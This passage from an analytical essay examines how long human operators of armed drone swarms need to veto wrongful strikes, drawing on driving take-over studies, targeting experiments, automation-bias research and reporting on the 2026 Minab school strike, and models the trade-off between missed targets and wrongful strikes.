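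Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and situation. They favour an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need and adds a buffer. A swarm's control station could likewise allow more time when a camera shows that the operator is looking at another screen. The prediction would have to be accurate for slow responses as well as typical ones, and extra time may not be available if the target is about to leave.

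### Differences between a driver and a swarm operator

A take-over request warns the driver that she must take over from the automation. De Winter and colleagues note that 93 per cent of the take-over times in Zhang and colleagues' summary were measured after such a request. A strike alert informs the operator of a planned strike but doesn't warn her that something is wrong. The software issues the same alert whether it has found a rocket launcher or mistaken a lorry for one, so she has to notice any mistake herself.

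In driving, the closest equivalent is a silent failure, in which the automation makes a mistake without warning the driver. De Winter and colleagues say that researchers have studied these failures too little, even though they matter in practice. They cite Boggs and colleagues (2020), who analyzed 159,840 cases in which automated test cars returned to human control. The human started the change in three-quarters of them.

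Drivers who receive a take-over request know that they should take control, but a swarm's operator should usually do nothing if most of the swarm's announcements are right. After fifty correct announcements, she may be slower to consider that the fifty-first is wrong. A driving experiment in which every request requires action cannot measure any such delay.

Participants in these experiments also have good reason to expect an alert. Most of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed tested the same people under more than one condition, and drivers responded about a second faster the second time. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, requests came every 30 to 45 seconds. A swarm operator may wait much longer without knowing when the next alert will come.

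Few of the drivers had time to become tired, since De Winter and colleagues found that the median driving time was 36 minutes, including practice. An operator who has watched empty farmland for six hours may be much less alert. They also note that 96 per cent of the studies used simulators, where a mistake injures nobody. Participants may therefore feel less need to hurry, which would make their response times longer than they would be on a road.

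Response times in real cars were shorter in at least one set of records. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected from four manufacturers. That average may not apply to ordinary drivers, because automated test cars often carry trained safety drivers whose job is to watch the road.

A swarm operator could respond faster than a driver in some respects, because she may already have a hand on the controls, while a driver may have to put down a phone, sit up and find the pedals. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which moving the arms from another task back to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the request. A trained operator with a cancel button under her finger would avoid most of that delay.

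But a driver can start braking before finishing the decision, then press harder, ease off or steer instead. A swarm operator who has only a cancel button has to decide before she presses it. If her first press paused the strike and gave her time to look further, take-over times would be a better guide to the length of the first window.

Liang and colleagues report that Gold and colleagues (2013) found low situation awareness in drivers even when they had seven seconds to respond. Situation awareness means knowing what is present, what it means and what it will do next. A driver may be able to brake safely without all of this, but an operator needs much of it to tell whether a strike is wrong.

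In the invented strike from the first section, the operator needed four seconds to find the lorry in the picture and another four to judge its load and press cancel. Take-over studies are most useful for estimating how long the first step takes.

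## How long it takes to judge whether a target is right

An operator can find the right picture within three seconds but fail to stop a wrongful strike because she doesn't recognise that the target is wrong. The catch rate *V(w)* is the share of wrongly announced targets that a human recognises and vetoes within a window of length *w*. If a swarm announces 100 wrong targets and its operators veto 60 of them within ten seconds, *V*(10) is 0.6.

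For the first few seconds the catch rate is zero, since nobody can notice an alert, judge a picture and press a button instantly. It then rises, and finally levels off at a ceiling, because some errors would escape the operator however long she looked. In symbols,

*V(w)* = *c* × P(*T* ≤ *w*),

where *c* is the ceiling, the share of wrong targets she would veto with unlimited time. *T* is the time she takes to veto one of those targets, and P(*T* ≤ *w*) is the chance that she finishes before the window closes.

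An invented example gives the curve a shape. Suppose nobody can veto in under three seconds, the ceiling is 70 per cent, and after three seconds the operator has the same chance in every second of catching an error that she is able to recognise. If that takes her five more seconds on average, then for windows longer than three seconds

*V(w)* = 0.7 × (1 − e^(−(*w* − 3)/5)).

| Window | Wrong targets vetoed |
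|---|---|
| 3 seconds | None |
| 5 seconds | 23% |
| 10 seconds | 53% |
| 20 seconds | 68% |
| 30 seconds | 70% |

On this curve, going from five seconds to ten more than doubles the catch rate, while going from 20 to 30 adds two percentage points. The curve also implies that simultaneous alerts could sharply reduce the catch rate. If three alerts arrive together and an operator gives each a third of a ten-second window, she catches about 4 per cent of the errors. If she spends all ten seconds on one alert and ignores the others, she catches 53 per cent of the errors in that one, or 18 per cent across all three. The 4 per cent figure is too low if she has to notice the alerts only once, but dividing her attention equally may still be the worse choice.

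A useful test has to count the strikes on right targets that operators cancel as well as the wrong targets they catch, because a high catch rate alone does not prove good judgment. An operator who cancelled every strike would catch every wrong target, and one who tossed a coin would catch about half of them while cancelling about half of the strikes on right targets.

### What people learn from a longer look

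In radiology, more viewing time improves detection, but only up to a limit. In a 1988 experiment by Oestmann and colleagues, radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second detected 70 per cent of obvious cancers and 30 per cent of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 and 74 per cent. Trained people who knew what to look for could therefore detect most obvious cancers at a glance, but they still missed about a quarter of the subtle ones even with unlimited time.

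Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) mention that experiment in the introduction to *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, and they tested many more viewing times. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic from a driver's seat. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on an overhead view of the road and marked each one as slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own.

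Participants' errors in the number of cars did not fall significantly after 7 seconds, and their errors in position did not fall significantly after 12. Their errors in speed were still falling at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can follow them and see how they move. The eye-tracking data fit this account, since participants glanced at the mirrors less often as the clip went on.

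A swarm operator may work in the same order. She might see within seconds that a lorry is standing beside a farmhouse, but need longer to tell whether the people near it are loading rockets or unloading pipes. The exact times do not apply to her, because remembering six cars is a different task from recognising one wrong target, and she can ignore much of what she sees.

In the same experiment, participants who said they had enough time did not perform measurably better than those who said they had too little. This is a reason not to set the veto window by operators' own impressions.

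Knowing where things are is also different from making the right decision. *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) tested decisions with similar clips, some of which showed a car stopped directly ahead. After each clip, the 32 participants had up to five seconds to choose between doing nothing, steering left, steering right and braking. After clips of three to nine seconds, about 95 per cent of decisions were right when there was no hazard, and 75 to 80 per cent when there was one. After one-second clips, participants did poorly in both cases.

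The lower figure may understate how well people would do with a veto, because a driver who noticed the stopped car could still steer the wrong way, while an operator has only one possible action. If any action counts as a veto, participants vetoed 480 of the 512 clips with a hazard, or 94 per cent, even with the one-second clips included. They also acted needlessly in 29 of the 384 clips without a hazard, about 8 per cent. But a stopped car that fills the lane ahead is far easier to recognise as a problem than a lorry-load of drainage pipes that software has labelled a launcher.

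Clips longer than three seconds did little to improve decisions about the hazard. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the cars blocking an escape route became apparent only near the end of each clip. Veto windows can fail in the same way. If a tree hides the lorry's load for the first eight seconds of a ten-second countdown, the operator has only two seconds to look at it.

At the end of the one-second clips that showed a hazard, only 10 per cent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror, compared with 48 per cent when the road was clear. Psychologists call this narrowing of attention weapon focus, after witnesses who remember a gun but not the person holding it. An operator with very little time may likewise stare at the object inside the software's box and miss children beside it.

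### Hidden hazards take longer

Some hazards are less obvious than a stopped car, such as a parked van that could hide a pedestrian. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) used a driving simulator to test how soon people notice such hazards after taking back control from automation. Drivers spent more than a minute on another task without looking at the road, then resumed driving 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. A comparison group drove manually throughout.

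People who had been driving all along detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than drivers who had four seconds, and drivers needed at least eight seconds to match them. That standard is useful but modest, since people who are driving also miss hazards. It has no clear equivalent for a swarm operator, because nobody flies the drones by hand.

A similar experiment compared shorter times. Fifty people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself, and a warning came either four or six seconds before they had to take over. Those with four seconds looked at 29 per cent of the hidden hazards, and those with six looked at 47 per cent, still less than half. Drivers may have understood even fewer, since looking at a hazard does not guarantee understanding it.

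In both experiments, the measured time included looking up from another task, as a veto window does. The results suggest that, for errors an operator has to search for, the catch rate changes steeply with time at around five seconds. They do not establish the catch rate for a picture of a suspected rocket launcher at five seconds or any other window length.

### Shoot or hold fire

In the closest recent experiment on targeting, *Optimisation cognitive de la prise de décision dans les systèmes fortement automatisés*, Hurault, Froger and colleagues (2025) tested 70 French fighter aircrew, who make such decisions for a living. Each trial began with a five-second written briefing that gave the type of target, a landmark, the target's position relative to the landmark, and the direction of attack. Participants then watched a ten-second simulated dive towards a target. They were to shoot only if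 all four details matched the video, as was the case in half of the trials.

| Group | Correct decisions | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 72.8% | 6.6 seconds |
| Less experienced crew | 54.6% | 7.1 seconds |
| Less experienced crew after 45 minutes of training | 61.5% | 6.4 seconds |

Before their training, the less experienced crew did barely better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. They averaged 97 hours in fighters, so they were not beginners. The experts averaged about 1,180 hours and were faster and more accurate.

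Before training, crews across both groups were right in 69 per cent of the trials in which they should have held fire, so they would have let through about three wrong targets in ten. On average they answered with about three seconds of video left, so running out of time probably did not cause most of the errors. A longer clip might have encouraged them to check the details again, but Hurault and colleagues kept the length fixed, so the experiment cannot show how accuracy changes with the time available.

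After training, accuracy rose by about seven percentage points and decisions became faster. No group repeated the test without the training, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the task, and nobody tested whether the gain lasted. Even so, training seems at least as promising as slightly lengthening the veto window, and it does not delay the strike.

Before the experiment, Hurault and colleagues collected 40 accounts of real operations from 16 experienced crew members. Thirty-four of the accounts included a decision about whether to shoot, and in 28 of those the crew held fire. People choose which incidents to describe, so the accounts don't show how often crews refuse. A crew that runs out of time in a cockpit does not shoot, but under management by exception, someone would have had to press a button before a deadline to hold fire in each of those 28 cases.

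*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) is an older laboratory study that looks more directly at what happens when software recommends the target. Its 18 participants matched weapons to enemy targets with different kinds of computer support. Reliable support made them faster. When a generally reliable computer made a mistake, their accuracy suffered more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. A swarm that announces a strike goes further than recommending one, because it has already made the decision.

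The effect of a short time limit can also depend on whether people see the evidence or the recommendation first. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. When the computer's advice came first, the shorter time made decisions worse both for people who had the computer's help and for those who didn't. When people inspected the image before seeing the advice, the shorter time made decisions worse only for those without the computer's help.

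In a veto window, the alert normally arrives with the software's label attached, so the operator sees the label before she has judged the picture herself, which is the less favourable order. A designer could instead show the picture alone for the first few seconds and then add the label and score. The operator would have to form her own view first, but she would have less time to compare it with the label and score.

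### Deference and distrust

An operator who trusts the software too much may judge targets no better with a long veto window than with a short one, while one who distrusts it may catch more errors but also cancel more correct strikes. Both tendencies have appeared in recent military experiments.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

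In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, so following it could not cause an error. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of civilians would switch. The cadets had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, an order that the luggage experiment suggests is favourable.

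Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice from the AI in 44 per cent of rounds (229 of 516). The figure is doubtful, though it would otherwise be strong evidence of distrust, because the 516 rounds seem to include those in which the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's and there was nothing to change. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 easier rounds with advice, close to the reported 516. If the advice was right in half of the 516, cadets were counted as rejecting it in 229 of about 258 rounds, which is hard to believe unless most of them already agreed with it.

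*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of distrust, from a test of 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, participants tended to distrust the aid, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this distrust and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully. But an operator with a ten-second window has to take time away from looking at the picture to read an explanation.

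In simulations reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, participants making decisions about lethal force did not necessarily give any weight to an aid's information. An on-screen warning, such as a note that a building may be a clinic, can therefore raise the catch rate only if the operator reads it and believes it.

Distrust of an automated system can also lead to a wrongful strike. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

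How far people defer also depends on what they are told about the software. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Deferring more to the tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. A confidence score of 91 per cent could also make a swarm operator more likely to defer, even if nobody has checked how often the software is right at that score.

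Good software may make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people wrongly deferred to automation significantly more often when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a swarm is wrong in 100 of 1,000 announcements and its operator catches 60 of the errors. A better version is wrong only 20 times, but the operator has grown used to agreeing and catches six. Her catch rate has fallen from 60 to 30 per cent, yet wrongful strikes have also fallen, from 40 to 14. A low catch rate therefore does not prove that a system is more dangerous, though it does mean that the veto contributes less to its safety.

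### Errors that more time cannot reveal

In the harder rounds of the West Point experiment, one of the aircraft's three identifying features was completely hidden. Participants could not verify the advice, so Kahn and colleagues excluded these rounds when they measured deference. Military operators have to judge such cases too, which lowers the maximum catch rate they can achieve.

The ceiling is the product of two shares:

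*c* = *d* × *r*,

where *d* is the share of errors that the operator could detect from what she has in front of her, and *r* is the share of those that she would recognise and veto with ample time. If the screen contains evidence of 60 per cent of the errors and she would recognise 80 per cent of those, the ceiling is 48 per cent. She would then miss 52 wrong targets in every 100 even if the window lasted an hour. Training can raise *r*, but only better information can raise *d*.

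An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 showed how low *d* can be. A preliminary military investigation found that a Tomahawk missile hit the school because of a targeting mistake, according to The New York Times (2026). Officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the school building had once been part of the adjacent Iranian base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

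The strike on a school in Iran involved no swarm or veto window, and the target was a building that would still have been there the next day. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials said the compound was probably on a list the military had built up over decades. People would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Giving those reviewers a minute instead of ten seconds would probably not have helped.

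The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst recorded the change in 2019 with a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The military reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. Commanders could also have asked for an optional, separate check of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

Later reporting suggests that officials had been warned. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. It reports that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, more time could have prevented the strike, but only if officials had spent it checking the list before the attack. An operator who saw only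 the finished target could not have made up for the missing check.

Accounts conflict over AI's role in the strike. Albergotti's sources blamed people for failing to keep the target list up to date. Six months later, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review cited outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting software. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), relaying an American report, said some US Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

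These explanations are compatible, because analysts can fail to correct a record and officers can then trust software to catch the mistake when nobody designed it to do so. A swarm operator could make the same assumption if an alert showed a confidence score but not the age of the map behind it. She might take the score to mean that someone has confirmed soldiers still live in a building, when it only measures how closely the building resembles a barracks.

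The pace of the campaign may have made checks less likely. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using Maven, and that former officials think the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up. This does not establish that anyone rushed the review of the school, and the evidence will remain incomplete until the Pentagon publishes its findings. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had still not ordered a standard review of the intelligence.

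A swarm might have an advantage over a list of coordinates. According to Ifeng, satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A drone overhead might also have shown children in the yard. Live video can therefore raise *d* for errors about what a place is used for now. It helps much less with errors about things that are invisible from above, such as who is inside a building or who owns a lorry. To catch those errors, an operator needs other records, which someone must connect to her screen before the countdown starts.

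### What nobody has measured about swarm vetoes

No public experiment has measured *V(w)* for trained operators of an armed swarm. The driving studies vary the time but not the target, and the French study uses realistic targets but only one clip length. Cummings and Mitchell's small experiment had real veto boxes but did not compare window lengths.

Researchers could test veto windows directly by randomly assigning lengths of, say, 3, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60 seconds and recording how many wrong targets and how many right ones operators veto. They would use mistakes the swarm's own software had made, because invented errors may be easier to spot. Some sessions would need to include several alerts at once, and some would need to last for hours. Researchers would also have to find out how many of the software's mistakes an expert could recognise from the operator's screen with no time limit. Otherwise,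 they couldn't tell whether a low catch rate meant that the window was too short or that the screen didn't show the necessary evidence.

A realistic test of this kind would take many hours of operators' time. To estimate a catch rate of around 50 per cent to within five percentage points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, researchers need about 384 wrong targets for each window. If one announcement in 50 is wrong, each window requires 19,200 announcements. At one a minute, testing six windows would take 1,920 hours, or 48 hours for each of 40 operators. The actual total would be higher, because repeated decisions by the same person resemble one another.

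Researchers could save time by making half of the announcements wrong, as in the French study. But operators would then expect errors and look for them, so they would probably catch a larger share than they would with a swarm that is usually right. A military that already trains operators for hundreds of hours could avoid this problem by placing occasional wrong targets in ordinary simulator sessions and recording the results.

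## Weighing missed targets against wrongful strikes

Counting only hits always favours a veto window of zero, while counting only wrongful strikes favours a very long window or no strikes at all. Combining the two requires a judgement about how bad a wrongful strike is compared with the good that a right one does. The calculation below is illustrative, because nobody has measured its inputs for a real swarm, but it shows which inputs matter and how they interact.

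### The value of an announcement

Let *p* be the share of announcements that are wrong, *B* the value of a right strike and *H* the harm of a wrongful one. *B* is the difference between hitting the target and letting it go, so a missed target scores zero. *V(w)* is again the operator's catch rate. *S(w)* here means the share of objects still exposed after *w* extra seconds, counting only those that a strike with no window would have reached. If right and wrong objects leave at the same rate, an announcement has an expected value of

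*U(w)* = *S(w)* × [(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*(1 − *V(w)*)].

Suppose that one announcement in ten is wrong and that a wrongful strike does five times as much harm as a right one does good, so *p* = 0.1 and *H* = 5*B*. Exposures may end at any moment and last *m* seconds on average, which makes *S(w)* equal to e^(−*w*/*m*). The operator can veto nothing in the first three seconds. After that,

*V(w)* = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−(*w* − 3)/4)).

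She therefore catches at most 80 per cent of the errors, and those she can catch take her four more seconds on average.

Suppose a swarm makes 1,000 announcements with an average exposure of one minute, and that a right hit is worth *B* and a wrongful strike −5*B*. With no window, the swarm hits 900 right targets and makes 100 wrongful strikes, for a total of 400*B*. With a ten-second window, about 15 per cent of the objects leave, so 762 right targets and 85 wrong ones remain. The operator vetoes 56 of the wrong ones, which leaves 29 wrongful strikes and a total of roughly 620*B*. The window therefore loses 138 hits and prevents 71 wrongful strikes, 15 of them only because the object had already left.

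### Why the best window jumps to zero

Each extra second loses a fraction 1/*m* of the value that remains, and it gives the operator time to catch a few more errors. The best window is the one at which the loss and the gain are equal. For these numbers that happens at

*w* = 3 + 4 ln((*m* + 4)/8).

The formula finds the best window among those longer than three seconds, so a designer still has to compare that window with having none. The table shows this comparison, with outcomes per 1,000 announcements.

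| Average exposure | Best window | Right targets hit | Wrongful strikes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 seconds | 870 | 20 | 768*B* |
| 3 minutes | 16 seconds | 826 | 22 | 718*B* |
| 1 minute | 11 seconds | 745 | 25 | 621*B* |
| 20 seconds | 7 seconds | 622 | 32 | 461*B* |
| 10 seconds | None | 900 | 100 | 400*B* |

As exposures get shorter, the best veto window shrinks smoothly to about six seconds. Once the average exposure falls below about 14 seconds, no window is best. This sudden drop to zero occurs because the first three seconds of a window lose targets and catch no errors, and when targets leave very quickly, no window is long enough to make up for that loss. If exposures average 20 seconds, a window shorter than about four seconds is worse than none.

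A military that shortens its veto window second by second as targets get faster could therefore end up with two or three seconds, which is never the best length in this example. Correctly chosen targets can escape during that time, but it is too short for the operator to veto a strike.

The exact length of the window matters less when targets stay exposed longer. With an average exposure of ten minutes, any window between 10 and 60 seconds achieves at least 93 per cent of the best total. With an average of one minute, a window six seconds shorter than the best loses 15 per cent of the value, while one six seconds longer loses 5 per cent. A designer who is unsure of the inputs therefore has some reason to err on the long side.

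The case for no window also assumes that waiting delays the strike. If the drone flies towards the target while the operator decides, and the first ten seconds add no delay, a ten-second window raises the total from 400*B* to about 730*B*, no matter how short the exposures are.

### When a strike needs a minimum window

If a wrongful strike does twenty times as much harm as a correct one does good, the same swarm with no veto window produces 900*B* − 2,000*B*, a loss of 1,100*B*. Not striking at all produces zero. Striking is better than not striking only when the operator catches more than 55 per cent of the errors, and she needs about 7.7 seconds to reach that rate.

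Dwell time does not affect this minimum, because *S(w)* shrinks the value of a strike but can't make a negative value positive. If targets leave too quickly for the commander to give the operator 7.7 seconds, the strike should not happen.

For the five average exposures in the table, the best windows are now 28, 23, 19, 15 and 13 seconds. When exposures average ten seconds, the best choice is no window if *H* = 5*B* and a 13-second window if *H* = 20*B*, even though only 28 per cent of the right targets would still be there at the end of it. Two people who agree about every measurement could therefore disagree about whether to have a window at all.

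In general, a strike is worth making only if

*V(w)* > 1 − (1 − *p*)*B* / (*pH*).

If one announcement in ten is wrong, strikes have positive value without any window as long as *H* is less than 9*B*. Between 9*B* and 45*B*, they have positive value only if the window is long enough. Above 45*B*, no window is long enough, because this operator misses a fifth of the errors however long she looks.

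The assumption that right and wrong objects leave at the same rate favours the attacker, because a rocket crew has a reason to drive away and a farmer unloading drainage pipes doesn't. If wrong objects stay throughout the window, the minimum window for *H* = 20*B* rises from 7.7 to about 9 seconds when right targets stay for a minute on average. When right targets stay for only 20 seconds on average, no window gives the strike a positive value, since they leave before the operator has caught enough errors. Separate records of how long right and wrong objects stay would show how much the assumption matters.

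### Inputs other than dwell time

The next table keeps the average exposure at one minute and changes one input at a time.

| Change from the first example | Best window |
|---|---|
| No change | 11 seconds |
| 2% of announcements wrong | None |
| 5% of announcements wrong | 8 seconds |
| 20% of announcements wrong | 15 seconds |
| Wrongful strike as harmful as a right one is valuable | None |
| Wrongful strike 20 times as harmful | 19 seconds |
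| Operator takes 8 seconds on average after the first three | 15 seconds |
| Operator can catch at most 40% of errors | 10 seconds |

Dwell time is the same in every row, but the best veto window ranges from zero to 19 seconds. A military therefore can't justify a five-second window only by how quickly launchers drive away. The right length also depends on its software's error rate, how often its operators catch errors, and the harm it expects from a mistake.

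A slower operator needs a longer window when targets stay for a minute. But if exposures average 20 seconds and *H* = 5*B*, it is best to give her no window at all, because too many targets leave before she can help. If training cuts the operator's average time from the original four seconds to two, the best window for one-minute targets shortens to between eight and nine seconds, and the total value rises from 621*B* to 672*B*.

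Broader models of automation show effects in the same direction. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) adds together the costs of running an automated system, the costs of human oversight and the expected harm from failures. Expected harm is the chance of a failure, times the chance that it leads to harm, times the severity of that harm. The best level of automation falls as failures become more likely or more severe, and as oversight becomes cheaper. For a swarm, the main loss from oversight is the correct targets that leave during the veto window.

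*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a simulation study of handing control between humans and AI, shows how a single total can hide important changes. A higher penalty on human time led to less human control and more incidents, but at the higher of two risk settings, a score for final quality still improved. In the swarm example, wrongful strikes triple between the last two rows of the first table, while the total value falls by only 13 per cent. Anyone who uses such a calculation should see the number of wrongful strikes as well as the total value.

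*p* is also an average, and a swarm's confidence may vary widely between targets. Suppose a swarm announces three strikes, two with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and one with a 26 per cent chance, so that the average is still 10 per cent. With *H* = 5*B* and one-minute exposures, the best policy gives the doubtful strike a 17-second window and the other two none. With *H* = 20*B*, it gives the two strikes less likely to be wrong ten seconds each and drops the doubtful one, because even unlimited review could not make it worthwhile.

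*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) develops a method for this kind of selection. Its software compares the expected loss from deciding a case itself with the expected loss from referring it to a person, whose errors depend on how many other cases she has. Applied to a swarm, the method could keep an operator from having to split ten seconds among three alerts. It would work only if the software's confidence scores were accurate, since the operator would never see the cases it got wrong with high confidence.

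### Vetoes that cancel the right strike

An operator can also cancel a strike on a real launcher. If *M(w)* is the share of right targets that she vetoes by mistake, the value becomes

*U(w)* = *S(w)* × [(1 − *p*)*B*(1 − *M(w)*) − *pH*(1 − *V(w)*)].

Suppose mistaken vetoes build up over time in the same way as correct ones, but level off at 10 per cent. In the first example, with *H* = 5*B* and one-minute exposures, the best window shortens only slightly, from 11.3 seconds to 10.8. The total falls from 621*B* to 556*B*, and having no window is now best when the average exposure is below about 17 seconds, rather than 14.

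Even if review took no time, a veto would help only if

*V(w)* / *M(w)* > (1 − *p*)*B* / (*pH*).

In the first example the right-hand side is 1.8, so the operator must be at least 1.8 times as likely to cancel a wrong strike as a right one. Cancelling by coin toss would cut the total from 400*B* to 200*B*. The requirement gets stricter as the software improves. With one wrong announcement in a hundred, she must be about twenty times as likely to cancel a wrong strike as a right one. In the driving experiment by Lu, Happee and de Winter, people were about twelve times as likely to act when there was a hazard as when there was none. That ratio would be well above the 1.8 needed in the first example, but below the twenty needed at the lower error rate.

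Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply the same reasoning to a weapon that strikes unless a human aborts. They use signal detection theory, which describes how an observer should separate targets from similar-looking objects when the evidence is uncertain. The observer compares how likely the evidence would be if the object were a target with how likely it would be if it were not. In the terms used here, she should let a strike proceed only if that ratio is above

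*p* / (1 − *p*) × *H* / *B*.

When *H* = 5*B*, the threshold is 0.56, so a picture that fits a launcher and a farm lorry equally well should not stop the strike. The threshold rises to 2.2 when *H* = 20*B*, and the same picture should then stop it. The choice between management by exception and management by consent matters most when the operator is still undecided as time runs out. On these numbers, exception is the better default only when *H* is below 9*B*.

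Because Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time, approving and vetoing are the same decision in it. The model also assumes a perfectly rational operator whose information is independent of the machine's. A swarm operator who studies the same camera image as the software may make the same mistakes. She would add more with another source, such as a map of recent farm traffic or a second drone's view from the side.

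### Who should decide in the last seconds

Engineers developed expected-value comparisons of this kind well before armed swarms. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. It requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the prior probability of a failure, and the benefit of right decisions and harm of wrong ones, none of which can be found by comparing response times. They also discuss criteria other than expected value, which matters to anyone who thinks a small chance of disaster should count for more than it does in an average.

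*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes an engine failure while an aircraft is accelerating for take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1. Above that speed, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to act. The alert may be false, the pilot may misread the situation, and a late decision can be as harmful as a wrong one.

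Inagaki compared expected losses and showed that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer should decide when it has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those points, it depends on the situation. Changing the display from "Engine failure" to "Go" or "Abort" means the pilot doesn't have to interpret the warning, but in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with this change alone than with shifting authority.

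This is a good argument against insisting on human authority when the human cannot use it, but a weaker one for letting a swarm strike. An aircraft near V1 must either stop or take off, and both choices are dangerous. A drone can usually turn away, and the result is a missed target. Giving the computer authority in the last seconds also does not settle whether it should strike or cancel. With *H* = 20*B* and an operator who has had no time to judge, cancelling has the smaller expected loss.

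*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares warnings with automatic braking when the car ahead is slowing sharply and the driver has not braked. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer detects both the danger and the driver's failure to brake, and the driver then responds. Automatic braking does not need the driver to respond. If these three steps succeeded 95, 99 and 80 per cent of the time, a warning would work 75 per cent of the time and automatic braking 94 per cent.

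False alarms do more harm when braking is automatic, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. When a veto window expires, the system strikes automatically, so a false alarm can kill. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the consequences of the machine's errors.

Inagaki and Sheridan also point out that a computer can reduce its false alarms by collecting information for longer, but this leaves the human less time to respond to a warning. A swarm designer faces the same trade-off. Suppose the swarm watches a vehicle for five more seconds before announcing a strike, and this halves its error rate from 10 to 5 per cent. With one-minute exposures and *H* = 5*B*, the best total rises from 621*B* to about 679*B*, even after accounting for the targets that leave in those five seconds. The operator's best veto window shortens from 11 seconds to 8.

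### Can anyone price a wrongful strike?

Many people would reject the calculation because its first step expresses a dead civilian as a multiple of a destroyed launcher. Lawyers have argued over a similar comparison for decades. The law of war limits the expected incidental harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target, in proportion to the military advantage. *H* measures the harm of striking a wrong target, but both the rule and *H* require someone to compare lives with military gains.

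In *Analogy at War*, Noll (2013) traces the complaint that military advantage and civilian harm have no common measure back to Poland and Syria, which raised it while negotiating a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians. He finds that legal specialists often admit they can't explain how the comparison works but apply it anyway, which he describes as going from agnosticism to allegiance. One of his examples is Joseph Holland, a legal officer at NATO's military headquarters, who wrote that no formula could balance the two sides and that commanders would never have a "proportionometer".

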